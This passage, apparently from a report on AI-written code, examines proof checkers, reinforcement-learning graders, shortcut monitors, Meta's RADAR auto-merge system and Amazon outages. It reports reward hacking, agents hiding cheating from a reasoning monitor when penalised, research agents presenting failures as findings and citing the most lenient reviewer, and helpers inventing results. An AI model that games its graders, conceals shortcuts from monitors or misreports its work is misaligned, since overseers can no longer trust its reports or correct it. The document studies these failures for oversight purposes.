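Finally, they ran the proof through several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages. This precaution was reasonable, since Lean's own checker had failed in July. A missing check let it accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false proof too, because of a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's, since its developers had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, as de Moura (2026) wrote in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. His claim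 in February that a proof "cannot be gamed" was too strong, but fooling both Lean's checker and nanoda took a different bug in each. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false result.

People also have to look at what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a case where Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different answers, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, that the compiler is always right. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran that check on Alpöge's proof and found only Lean's three standard assumptions (Rubinstein, 2026, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

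These checks showed that the hypothesis is true, but not why. A draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved. Five days after the release, Claude and people at Anthropic cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same checks. Mathematicians want an explanation for its own sake. A software team needs one to decide how to change the program, and a proof that the current version is correct doesn't provide one.

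### Which software has a usable specification

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had agreed on a short statement long before the proof existed. Not every theorem has such a statement. Xena describes an AI-written proof about the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Software specifications also differ in how short they are and how widely experts agree on them.

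| Part of the software | Source of the correct answer | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite of an existing program | The old program | Whether they still want the old behaviour |
| Compression, encryption, compilers | A published standard or a short property | Whether the formal version matches it |
| Protection against crashes and memory faults | Rules that apply to any program | Which parts the proof must cover |
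| Prices, taxes, permissions | Somebody's decision, written precisely | Exceptions that nobody mentioned |
| Layout and ease of use | The reactions of the people who use it | Almost everything |

The upper rows include some of the most important code. De Moura reports that Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, its system for deciding who may do what, and that Microsoft is verifying its main encryption library. Millions of people depend on components like these, and their purpose changes slowly, so a careful specification stays useful for long enough to justify the work of writing it.

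The shop's change falls mostly in the fourth row, but a team could still have caught all four faults with properties that it could test or prove:

- Orders of €50 or more ship free.
- Every order pays the same tax as it did before the change.
- The program never crashes on a valid order.
- The basket page always shows the charge that the customer will pay.

Only the first is specific to this change. The team could write the other three once and check every later change against them, revising them when the tax rules change. That is a much better use of a person's time than looking for the same faults in each new diff.

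The first property doesn't settle whether the €50 includes tax, or whether the shop counts the total before or after a voucher. An agent that turns the owner's sentence into a formal specification has to resolve both questions. It can ask the owner, in which case writing the specification has exposed a gap in the request. If it chooses without asking, the proof will be valid for a rule the owner never agreed to, and a plain-language summary may leave out the difference.

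*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such mismatches in mathematics, where AI systems changed the meaning of written proofs when translating them into Lean. It also shows that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language. Good translation is still possible in most cases, but someone who knows what the owner meant should read the result.

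Tests and proofs can't help with a rule that nobody thought of, such as one for the 40-kilogram parcel. They also can't help with a confusing checkout page, or with working code that METR's maintainers rejected because the next person would struggle to change it.

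## Whether AI supervision makes better coding models

A test that exposes the €50 fault can also help train the model that wrote the faulty code. Companies developing coding models use tests and AI reviewers to score a model's attempts at many tasks, then adjust the model to produce more work like the attempts that scored well. Accurate scoring improves the programs it writes later, but scoring errors can teach it a bad habit that recurs in thousands of them.

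### From a score to a better model

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps. First, the model attempts a task several times, and the attempts differ because it generates its words partly at random. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the shop's delivery change, and three of them waive the charge on an order of exactly €50.

Next, a grader scores each attempt. If the grader is a set of hidden tests that includes a €50 order, the three correct attempts get 1 and the other five get 0.

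Finally, the training software updates the model's weights. One common method subtracts the average score, here 0.375, from each attempt's score, which leaves the correct attempts with +0.625 and the wrong ones with −0.375. The software then makes the choices behind positive scores slightly more likely and those behind negative scores slightly less likely. If all eight attempts pass, every result is zero and the model learns nothing. A grader therefore stops helping once the model's programs always pass, even if some of them are still wrong.

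A simpler method, rejection sampling, keeps only the best of several attempts and trains the model to imitate it.

The score can combine several requirements. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which has agents build on their own earlier code, scores an attempt to speed up a software library like this:

Reward = c × v

Here c is 1 if the library still gives correct results, including in the functions that the agent sped up earlier, and v is 1 if the library has become faster by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, each is 0. Because the two are multiplied, a very fast library with wrong results earns nothing.

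Long tasks are harder to score because an agent may take hundreds of steps before the tests run, and a 0 at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Running the tests also takes time. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes two responses: models that score the steps along the way, and models that grade an agent's work against a written list of criteria without running it.

### Critics that help people grade

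Much of the feedback used to train language models once came from people, who compared a model's answers and said which they preferred. With this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, faulty code can earn as much reward as correct code if people overlook the fault. In June 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that pointed out problems in ChatGPT's code to help human graders notice more of them.

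*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by paid contractors, an LLM critic, and contractors working with the critic. The critic caught more bugs than the contractors alone. On code with naturally occurring model errors, graders preferred a model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

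This is close to the trial needed to show how much a person adds to an AI reviewer. The person improved precision but not recall. But the contractors were judging code from a chat assistant. Someone who maintains a program and knows its users might have found faults that the critic couldn't.

The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code. Training a model on such ratings reinforces its errors, so finding them is valuable even if the critic raises some false alarms.

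Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but suited simpler tasks and wasn't practical for everyday use. Its successor is the Codex reviewer, which OpenAI keeps separate from the graders it uses in training.

### How training exploits a weak score

Suppose a coding model properly solves a certain kind of task in 30% of its attempts, and in another 1% it takes a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the task. The training software keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. After training, shortcuts make up about 3% of what the model produces, because every shortcut passed while most of the other attempts failed.

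If the model's real skill stays the same, each further round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to proper attempts by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After four rounds, shortcuts make up 55% of all attempts. Judged by the pass rate alone, which has risen from 31% to 69%, the training would seem to be going very well, but the share of attempts that really solve the task has fallen from 30% to 13%.

In real training, the model also becomes more skilled, which slows the shift toward the shortcut. But the shortcut keeps its advantage on the tasks the model finds hardest, where proper attempts rarely pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without the model intending to cheat, because the training software reinforces whatever scored well.

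A weak grader therefore does more damage in training than in review. If it overlooks one kind of fault during review, some programs with that fault get through, but during training the model can learn to produce more of them.

### Why one grader isn't enough

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computing than writing it, because an agent may have to search widely for a correct change, while a reviewer needs only one good test to show that a change is wrong. In their experiment, a reviewer that used a small fraction of the computing spent on writing the code still found many of the serious faults that authors had confirmed.

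*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, takes almost the opposite view. It argues that agents now produce complicated programs easily, and that reliably checking them has become the harder problem. The two views are compatible, since one failed test is enough to reject a program, but passing many tests doesn't establish that it does what its owner wanted. A grader used in training has to do more than reject bad programs, because the model learns from the ones it accepts.

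According to the Qwen team, every grader measures a stand-in for what people want, and people often can't say what they want until a program gets it wrong. A good grader must be able to score huge numbers of attempts, reflect what the user really wanted, and remain hard to fool as the model improves. Tests can score that many attempts and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only part of what users want. AI judges can assess more of it, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to fool, but they can't score enough attempts.

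The team's experiments began with tests taken from real GitHub projects. Some tests checked for the wrong thing, such as a spelling mistake from the original code, and some instructions depended on a private Slack discussion. The team built an AI judge to find tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions, and compared its verdicts with people's. The best version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87%. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved an experimental Qwen model's results on two benchmarks but made little difference on a third.

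The filter also changes what a low score means. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. A company that assumed these were its hardest tasks would waste computing power on problems that nobody could solve as written.

Good tests didn't stop the model from taking shortcuts. In the training data, the agent retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Training amplifies this kind of advantage. The team had already closed off several obvious shortcuts, and attempts that used those shortcuts passed less often than average.

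The team then added a monitor that examines the whole record of an attempt, including the commands the agent ran and the files it opened, and reduces the reward when it detects a shortcut. This table compares the results of models trained with and without the monitor. A "clean" pass is one in which the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
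|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher pass rate on every benchmark, so a company that looked only at test scores would have chosen it. But more than 40% of its passes involved a shortcut, and the monitored model solved many more tasks without one.

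One serious weakness of these results is that the monitor that influenced the training was also used to classify passes as clean, so any shortcut it missed counted as honest work. To address this, an AI reviewer examined a sample of recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut after each stage of training, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. This should catch many new shortcuts, but people checking a sample of the "clean" passes would have provided better evidence.

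### Web pages, users and long projects

Tests are a poor measure of whether a web page looks good or is pleasant to use. For these tasks, the Qwen team gave an AI judge a checklist averaging about 26 items per task, covering things like layout, content and whether the buttons work. When the judge ranked eight models, its ranking had a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.91 with people's. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Many of those comparisons may have been close, and errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking. Training uses scores for single attempts, so a judge that ranks models well may still score those attempts unreliably.

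When trained with judges that saw only the code and screenshots, the model also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score without making the pages correspondingly better. The team replaced these judges with one that uses the page. One model plans actions, such as filling in a form and clicking a button. A browser carries them out, and another model scores recordings of what happened. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the model did better on new tasks.

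The team then used the judge to choose the best of every four attempts and trained a model on those. The model's score on a test graded by people rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judge, which chose the training examples.

The team's third source of feedback was conversations between senior engineers at the company and their coding assistant. An AI judge labelled 535,737 exchanges by whether the engineer's next message showed approval or disapproval. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied people usually move on to their next request. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about mistakes in carrying out the request and 21.1% were about misunderstandings. Training on these reactions improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one.

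Users know what they wanted, which tests and judges can only approximate. The shop's owner would complain if a €50 order still cost €55. But users react only to faults they notice, so a model trained on their reactions could learn to avoid visible mistakes while leaving security holes unfixed.

For long projects, where the instructions leave most details open, the team had an agent inspect the finished codebase and assess it over several rounds. Training on data selected by this agent gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly selected data. This is encouraging, but random selection is a weak baseline.

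The team concludes that no fixed grader stays useful as a model improves, so companies have to keep improving the graders too. Its own results support this, because the tests needed a filter, then a monitor, and the monitor needed regular updates.

### Penalties on a model's reasoning

One way to find shortcuts is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested what happens when training penalises a coding agent for reasoning that openly describes cheating. The agent largely stopped describing its cheating openly, but it kept cheating.

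The penalty was for writing about a shortcut, so a model could avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, because that would make the reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing.

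The Qwen team's monitor is less exposed to this problem because it checks what the agent does, such as which files the agent opens, and most shortcuts leave some record in those actions. But penalising the shortcuts it detects still favours the ones it misses, which is another reason to independently check the passes it marked as clean.

### AI that does AI research

All of this training depended on engineers to design the graders, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If AI could do that work too, coding models could improve with much less human direction. Three recent studies examined different parts of this work.

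The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and the tested models had never seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

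The test covers a single invention, and a model could be good at research without rediscovering an improvement of that size.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

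The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tried sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the failures as findings.

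The experiment included an AI reviewer, which never accepted a paper from the agents in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents couldn't use correct criticism to improve their research. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could still serve as a training signal if they distinguish good research from bad. Their experiment can't show whether the reviews do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

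Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Both models are now behind the best available, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the newest ones.

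OpenAI measures how agents do on more ordinary work, the tasks that its researchers give them. It estimated in November that agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

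Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reported that success varies greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

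Other measurements support this. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

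OpenAI's 46% is compatible with the rejection of the two papers. A researcher who delegates a three-hour task has already decided that it is worth doing and roughly what a good result looks like. Kirgis's agents had to make those decisions themselves. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but that division of work is changing. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said Codex helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

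### Who chooses and audits the score

AI supervision improves coding models. The Qwen team's AI judge led to web pages that people preferred, and its monitor greatly increased the share of passes without a recognised shortcut. A company that used only human graders could score far fewer attempts, and the CriticGPT research showed that some of those graders' verdicts would be wrong.

There is much less evidence that AI supervision can improve coding models without people choosing and auditing the score. The Qwen team decided what the judges should look for, compared the judges' verdicts with people's, and learned from its own engineers' complaints. An agent that can choose its own grader may favor a lenient one. Kirgis's two agents had several AI reviewing tools to choose from, and both gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited its approval of early drafts in their final reports.

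AI can still take over some of the auditing. The Qwen team had an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts. In Kirgis's experiment, the main agents were told to check their helpers' work, and they caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented results. Neither example shows how many problems both the agents and their checkers missed.

Auditing a training score takes much less human effort than reviewing code. One overlooked fault in a payment system can cost customers money, so someone who relies on reading has to read every risky change. In training, the main concern is how common a bad habit is, which a random sample can show. If someone spent 50 hours examining 300 randomly chosen clean passes, at ten minutes each, and found no hidden shortcut, the true rate would very probably be below 1%, even among millions of attempts. The sample would reveal only shortcuts that a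 person can recognise, and someone would have to take a new sample as the model changed.

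## What happened when AI-written changes went into use

Neither StrongDM nor OpenAI published fault rates for code that nobody had to read. Meta has published some figures for changes that AI approved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that picks out changes the company can merge without waiting for a human reviewer.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers could no longer keep up. In one year, the amount of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to coding agents. Together, the two increases would mean about three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

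### How RADAR approves a change

RADAR begins by checking where a change came from. One of its main sources is RACER, a Meta tool in which an agent carries out routine jobs such as deleting unused code or repairing broken tests. Each kind of job has a "runbook", a prepared set of instructions. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the last 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook has a daily limit of between ten and 2,000 changes. Meta excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that agents don't alter the testing system without a person checking the changes.

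A model trained on Meta's past incidents then gives the change a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause another incident. Runbooks with strong records can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes, and other AI sources can use it for the safest 20%. For changes written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%, and the author must also meet requirements on role and experience.

A language model then reads the change. It has to place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code, and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a logic error, a security hole or a large structural change sends the whole change to a person.

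Ordinary automatic checks must also pass. Approved changes from agents then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

Edits that follow a fixed rule, such as replacing an old function with a new one everywhere, skip the AI reviewer because people have already approved the rule. One part of the company has set its risk threshold so loosely that the score no longer restricts agents' changes, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead. RADAR's results therefore combine changes that were checked in different ways.

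By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. Developers reverted its changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

### How much of the gap comes from choosing safe changes

Most of the one-fiftieth figure could come from which changes RADAR accepts. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta has 1,000 changes, of which ten will cause an incident. The 100 flagged changes contain six of the ten, a rate of 6%. The other 900 contain four, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes are therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, before the AI reviewer has read any of them.

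In general, if the score flags a share g of changes and catches a share c of the incidents, the gap is:

Gap = (c / g) ÷ ((1 − c) / (1 − g))

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) gives earlier figures from tests of versions of Meta's score on past changes. The version then in use was a simple statistical model based on factors such as how many files a change modifies, how well the author knows them, and whether they had been involved in earlier incidents. The best of the newer versions was a language model trained on Meta's own changes. The table applies the formula to both models.

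| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught, statistical model | Gap | Incidents caught, language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 4.4 | 26% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 3.5 | 42% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 5.5 | 89% | 8.0 |

The last row matters most here because RADAR accepts the safer half of changes from its trusted runbooks. Even with the old statistical model's scores, that half would be 5.5 times as safe as the other. If the score accounts for a factor of between 5.5 and 13.5, something else must account for a further factor of roughly four to nine.

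Good reviewing could explain that, but RADAR also selects safe changes in other ways. It excludes runbooks with a recent incident and code subject to financial-reporting rules. The AI reviewer also affects which changes get through, and one that approved only corrections to comments would have almost no incidents, even if it couldn't recognise a bug. The changes that RADAR excludes also make the comparison group riskier.

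Adams and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't establish cause. They also argue that developers lose little knowledge by not reading RADAR's changes, because these are "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff". That argument is reasonable, but the same difference is a reason not to compare the two groups' incident rates.

The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because they are based on all 535,290 changes it reviewed. It merged only 331,720 of them, and a change that never enters the code can't cause an incident. Some of the others were presumably merged later, after a person had reviewed them. If none were, the incident rate among merged changes would be about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere, and the revert rate would be a little over half the rate elsewhere.

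A footnote may be more informative than either rate. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This loose wording seems to mean that human review wouldn't have prevented any of them, which bears directly on what a person adds after an AI reviewer has approved a low-risk change. But the experts were judging in hindsight and work for the company that built the system, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

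A randomised trial would provide better evidence. Meta could merge half of RADAR's approved changes immediately and have people review the other half first. But incidents are so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. If one approved change in 10,000 causes an incident and human review prevents half of these incidents, a trial with 500,000 changes in each group would have about 50 incidents without review and 25 with it, which would be a clear difference. But people would have to review 500,000 changes, which is the work RADAR was built to avoid.

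RADAR shows that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes without waiting for people and have few incidents as a result. The risk score may be more useful to everyone else. A team that can read only a quarter of its agents' code needs to know which quarter, and Meta's score seems to put most of the dangerous changes in a much smaller group than that. These changes had already been through Meta's normal review when they caused trouble, so the score is good for finding where a second look is worthwhile. However, Meta has an unusually long record of incidents to train the score on, and training on incidents leaves out faults that nobody reported, such as a shop charging €5 too much.

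### Looser thresholds and shorter waits

Meta later relaxed one of RADAR's risk thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation "without degrading safety", but they give no approval rate from before the switch. Their safety figures are the same totals for the whole rollout, which don't separate changes merged under the old threshold from those merged under the new one. The overall rate could still be one fiftieth if the first group had caused one incident and the second had caused ten.

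Eligibility rules and the models were changing during the same period. The outcomes also need to be interpreted carefully, because developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or revert a change only as a precaution. When several changes go live close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused the damage.

According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If it means they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%.

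The median time changes spent waiting for review and being reviewed fell by only 35%, so much of the saving may have come from other steps, such as merging approved changes automatically. The selection problem also applies here, because people would probably have handled these simple changes faster than average.

### Amazon's outages

Meta's figures give the number of incidents but no details about them. Amazon's outages of late 2025 and early 2026 are better documented, but Amazon and the press disagree about AI's role in them.

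Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* covers a Financial Times report that blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, for a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon instead blamed a person's mistake in setting up access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool or none. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false", but GeekWire noted that the newspaper said Amazon had acknowledged one.

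Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. But its remedies included a human check, compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

More serious failures followed in March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. One of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the problem. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, a line that was removed before the meeting.

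Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

This distinction matters for counting faults in AI-written code, because Amazon says there were none, but it matters less for deciding how far to trust AI. The engineer acted on a confident answer without checking it, which looks like automation bias. A second model that consulted the same wiki could easily have agreed with the first.

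According to internal documents reported by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV, Amazon showed customers wrong delivery times and lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March. Its AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Following that process might have prevented the outage.

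Reports also differ on what Amazon did next. Fortune (2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people had to review every change and engineers had to use a tool that records and approves changes.

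Both accounts could be literally true, because AI-assisted changes may have been one reason for a rule that covers every change to a critical system and doesn't single out engineers who use AI. Treadwell called the extra steps "controlled friction" and said they were temporary. For the longer term he promised both fixed automatic safeguards and ones run by AI agents, so Amazon was adding human review while it built more automated checks.

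None of this is a test of AI review. The public accounts don't show whether an AI reviewer examined any of the changes, or how many AI-assisted changes went live that week without trouble.

### Failures without a coding agent

Cloud services had large outages before agents wrote much of their code. In December 2021, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable caused many of the company's systems to behave unexpectedly. The resulting surge of traffic disrupted Netflix, Disney's theme parks and robot vacuum cleaners, according to Fortune (2021). Amazon blamed another AWS outage, before the one in December 2025, on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. Programs like these follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, but they can spread a mistake across a network faster than anyone can react.

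The outages of November 2026 are a warning against guessing at causes. On Friday 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country for more than four hours, and Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of that day. Within days, the bank Chase, United Airlines and other companies had trouble too. Many people suspected an attack or a runaway AI.

The explanations were more ordinary. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that the authorities eventually blamed the grounding on newly installed fibre-optic cable. Microsoft traced its outage to a repair it had released in July for the servers that sit in front of its office software. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the repair contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a particular kind of load. The faulty code had been live worldwide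 for over three months. A staged release would have exposed the bug only if that kind of load had occurred while engineers were watching.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff believes this and finds it the most worrying part, because the software failed even though people had designed, reviewed and tested it in the traditional way. He takes this as a reason not to weaken human review any further, but Monperrus could take it as evidence that human review was never a strong protection.

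AI did contribute indirectly to some of that month's failures. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), banks and the National Security Agency linked outages to rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) likewise describes IT teams hurrying to install patches, some of which then caused system failures.

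Suppose a bank installs 50 patches a month and one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. It can expect an outage every 20 months. If AI finds so many flaws that the bank has to install 500 patches a month, it can expect one every two months, even if the patches are as good as before. Rushing would raise the failure rate. A tenfold rise in patches is plausible, since Mozilla fixed more than ten times its usual number of Firefox security bugs in April. Leaving the flaws open could be even worse, so banks need better ways to test patches before installing them, and agents could do that work.

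### What happens to agents' changes after merging

Individual outages can't show whether AI-written code fails more often than other code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. That is roughly what would happen if AI code were no worse than people's. If an organisation has ten outages a year, AI writes 15% of its code, and each outage has a 15% chance of coming from that code, the chance of at least one such outage in the year is 80%.

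*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 26,283 merged pull requests and counted those that developers reverted within 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and the agent Devin's about 1.3 times as often as people's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from the rate for people.

Codex's changes didn't go through Meta's series of filters, yet they had a much lower revert rate than people's, so the filters may not fully explain RADAR's revert rate. Neither result shows why agents' changes are reverted less often. Codex may write better code, or developers may give it safer tasks.

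The same study counted how often people later edited the files that a change had touched. After dividing by the size of the change, files changed by Claude Code had the fewest later edits, with a median of 0.5 on the study's scale, compared with 5.3 for files changed by people. Few later edits may mean that the code is good or that nobody is using it. Dividing by size also makes agents that write long changes look better.

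Studies disagree about whether agents' changes cause more bugs than people's, perhaps partly because of how the researchers identified the bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, whose result slightly favoured agents, used a common automatic method. It searches for commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", then traces the lines that each fix altered back to whoever wrote them. This works when the faulty line itself needs correcting, as with the shop's "greater than 50". But a developer would fix the basket page that still shows a €5 charge by editing that page, which the delivery change never touched, so the method would wrongly attribute the bug to whoever wrote the page years earlier.

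*Who Finishes the Job?* looked for follow-up fixes to each merged change, then had people and an AI judge check which ones were real. This check should make the matches more reliable, which makes the study's less favourable result for agents somewhat more convincing. The paper also cites Rahman and Shihab's earlier findings that developers modify agents' code less often than people's, but that more of those modifications are corrections. If both findings hold, agents' code could look better in a count of edits or reverts and worse in a count of fixes.

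Merging is weak evidence that a change is good. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used SonarQube, a program that scans for known kinds of problem, to check code before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. Most of the new problems concerned maintainability, and many of those had high severity ratings. Bugs were less common but often severe. The researchers work at a university, not at Sonar, which makes the scanner.

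All of these studies count only faults in merged code, so they measure the combined effect of writing and review. Suppose agents put ten faults into every 100 changes and reviewers catch eight, while people put in five and reviewers catch three. Both groups end up with two faults per 100 merged changes, although agents wrote twice as many faults and their reviewers caught a larger share. To isolate the effect of AI review, researchers would need to send similar changes by the same writer to different kinds of reviewer. Xiang and colleagues did this with contest problems, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of software in use.

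### Whole projects after they adopt an AI tool

Some effects appear only when many changes accumulate. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't visibly adopted it. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of Cursor's configuration files, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched projects on programming language and on activity in the preceding months.

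The researchers compared how each group changed over the same period. If warnings rise in both groups, only the extra rise among the projects that adopted Cursor counts as its effect. This removes trends that affect all projects and lasting differences between them. It can't rule out the effect of other changes around the time a project adopted Cursor, such as the arrival of a new developer who brought it along.

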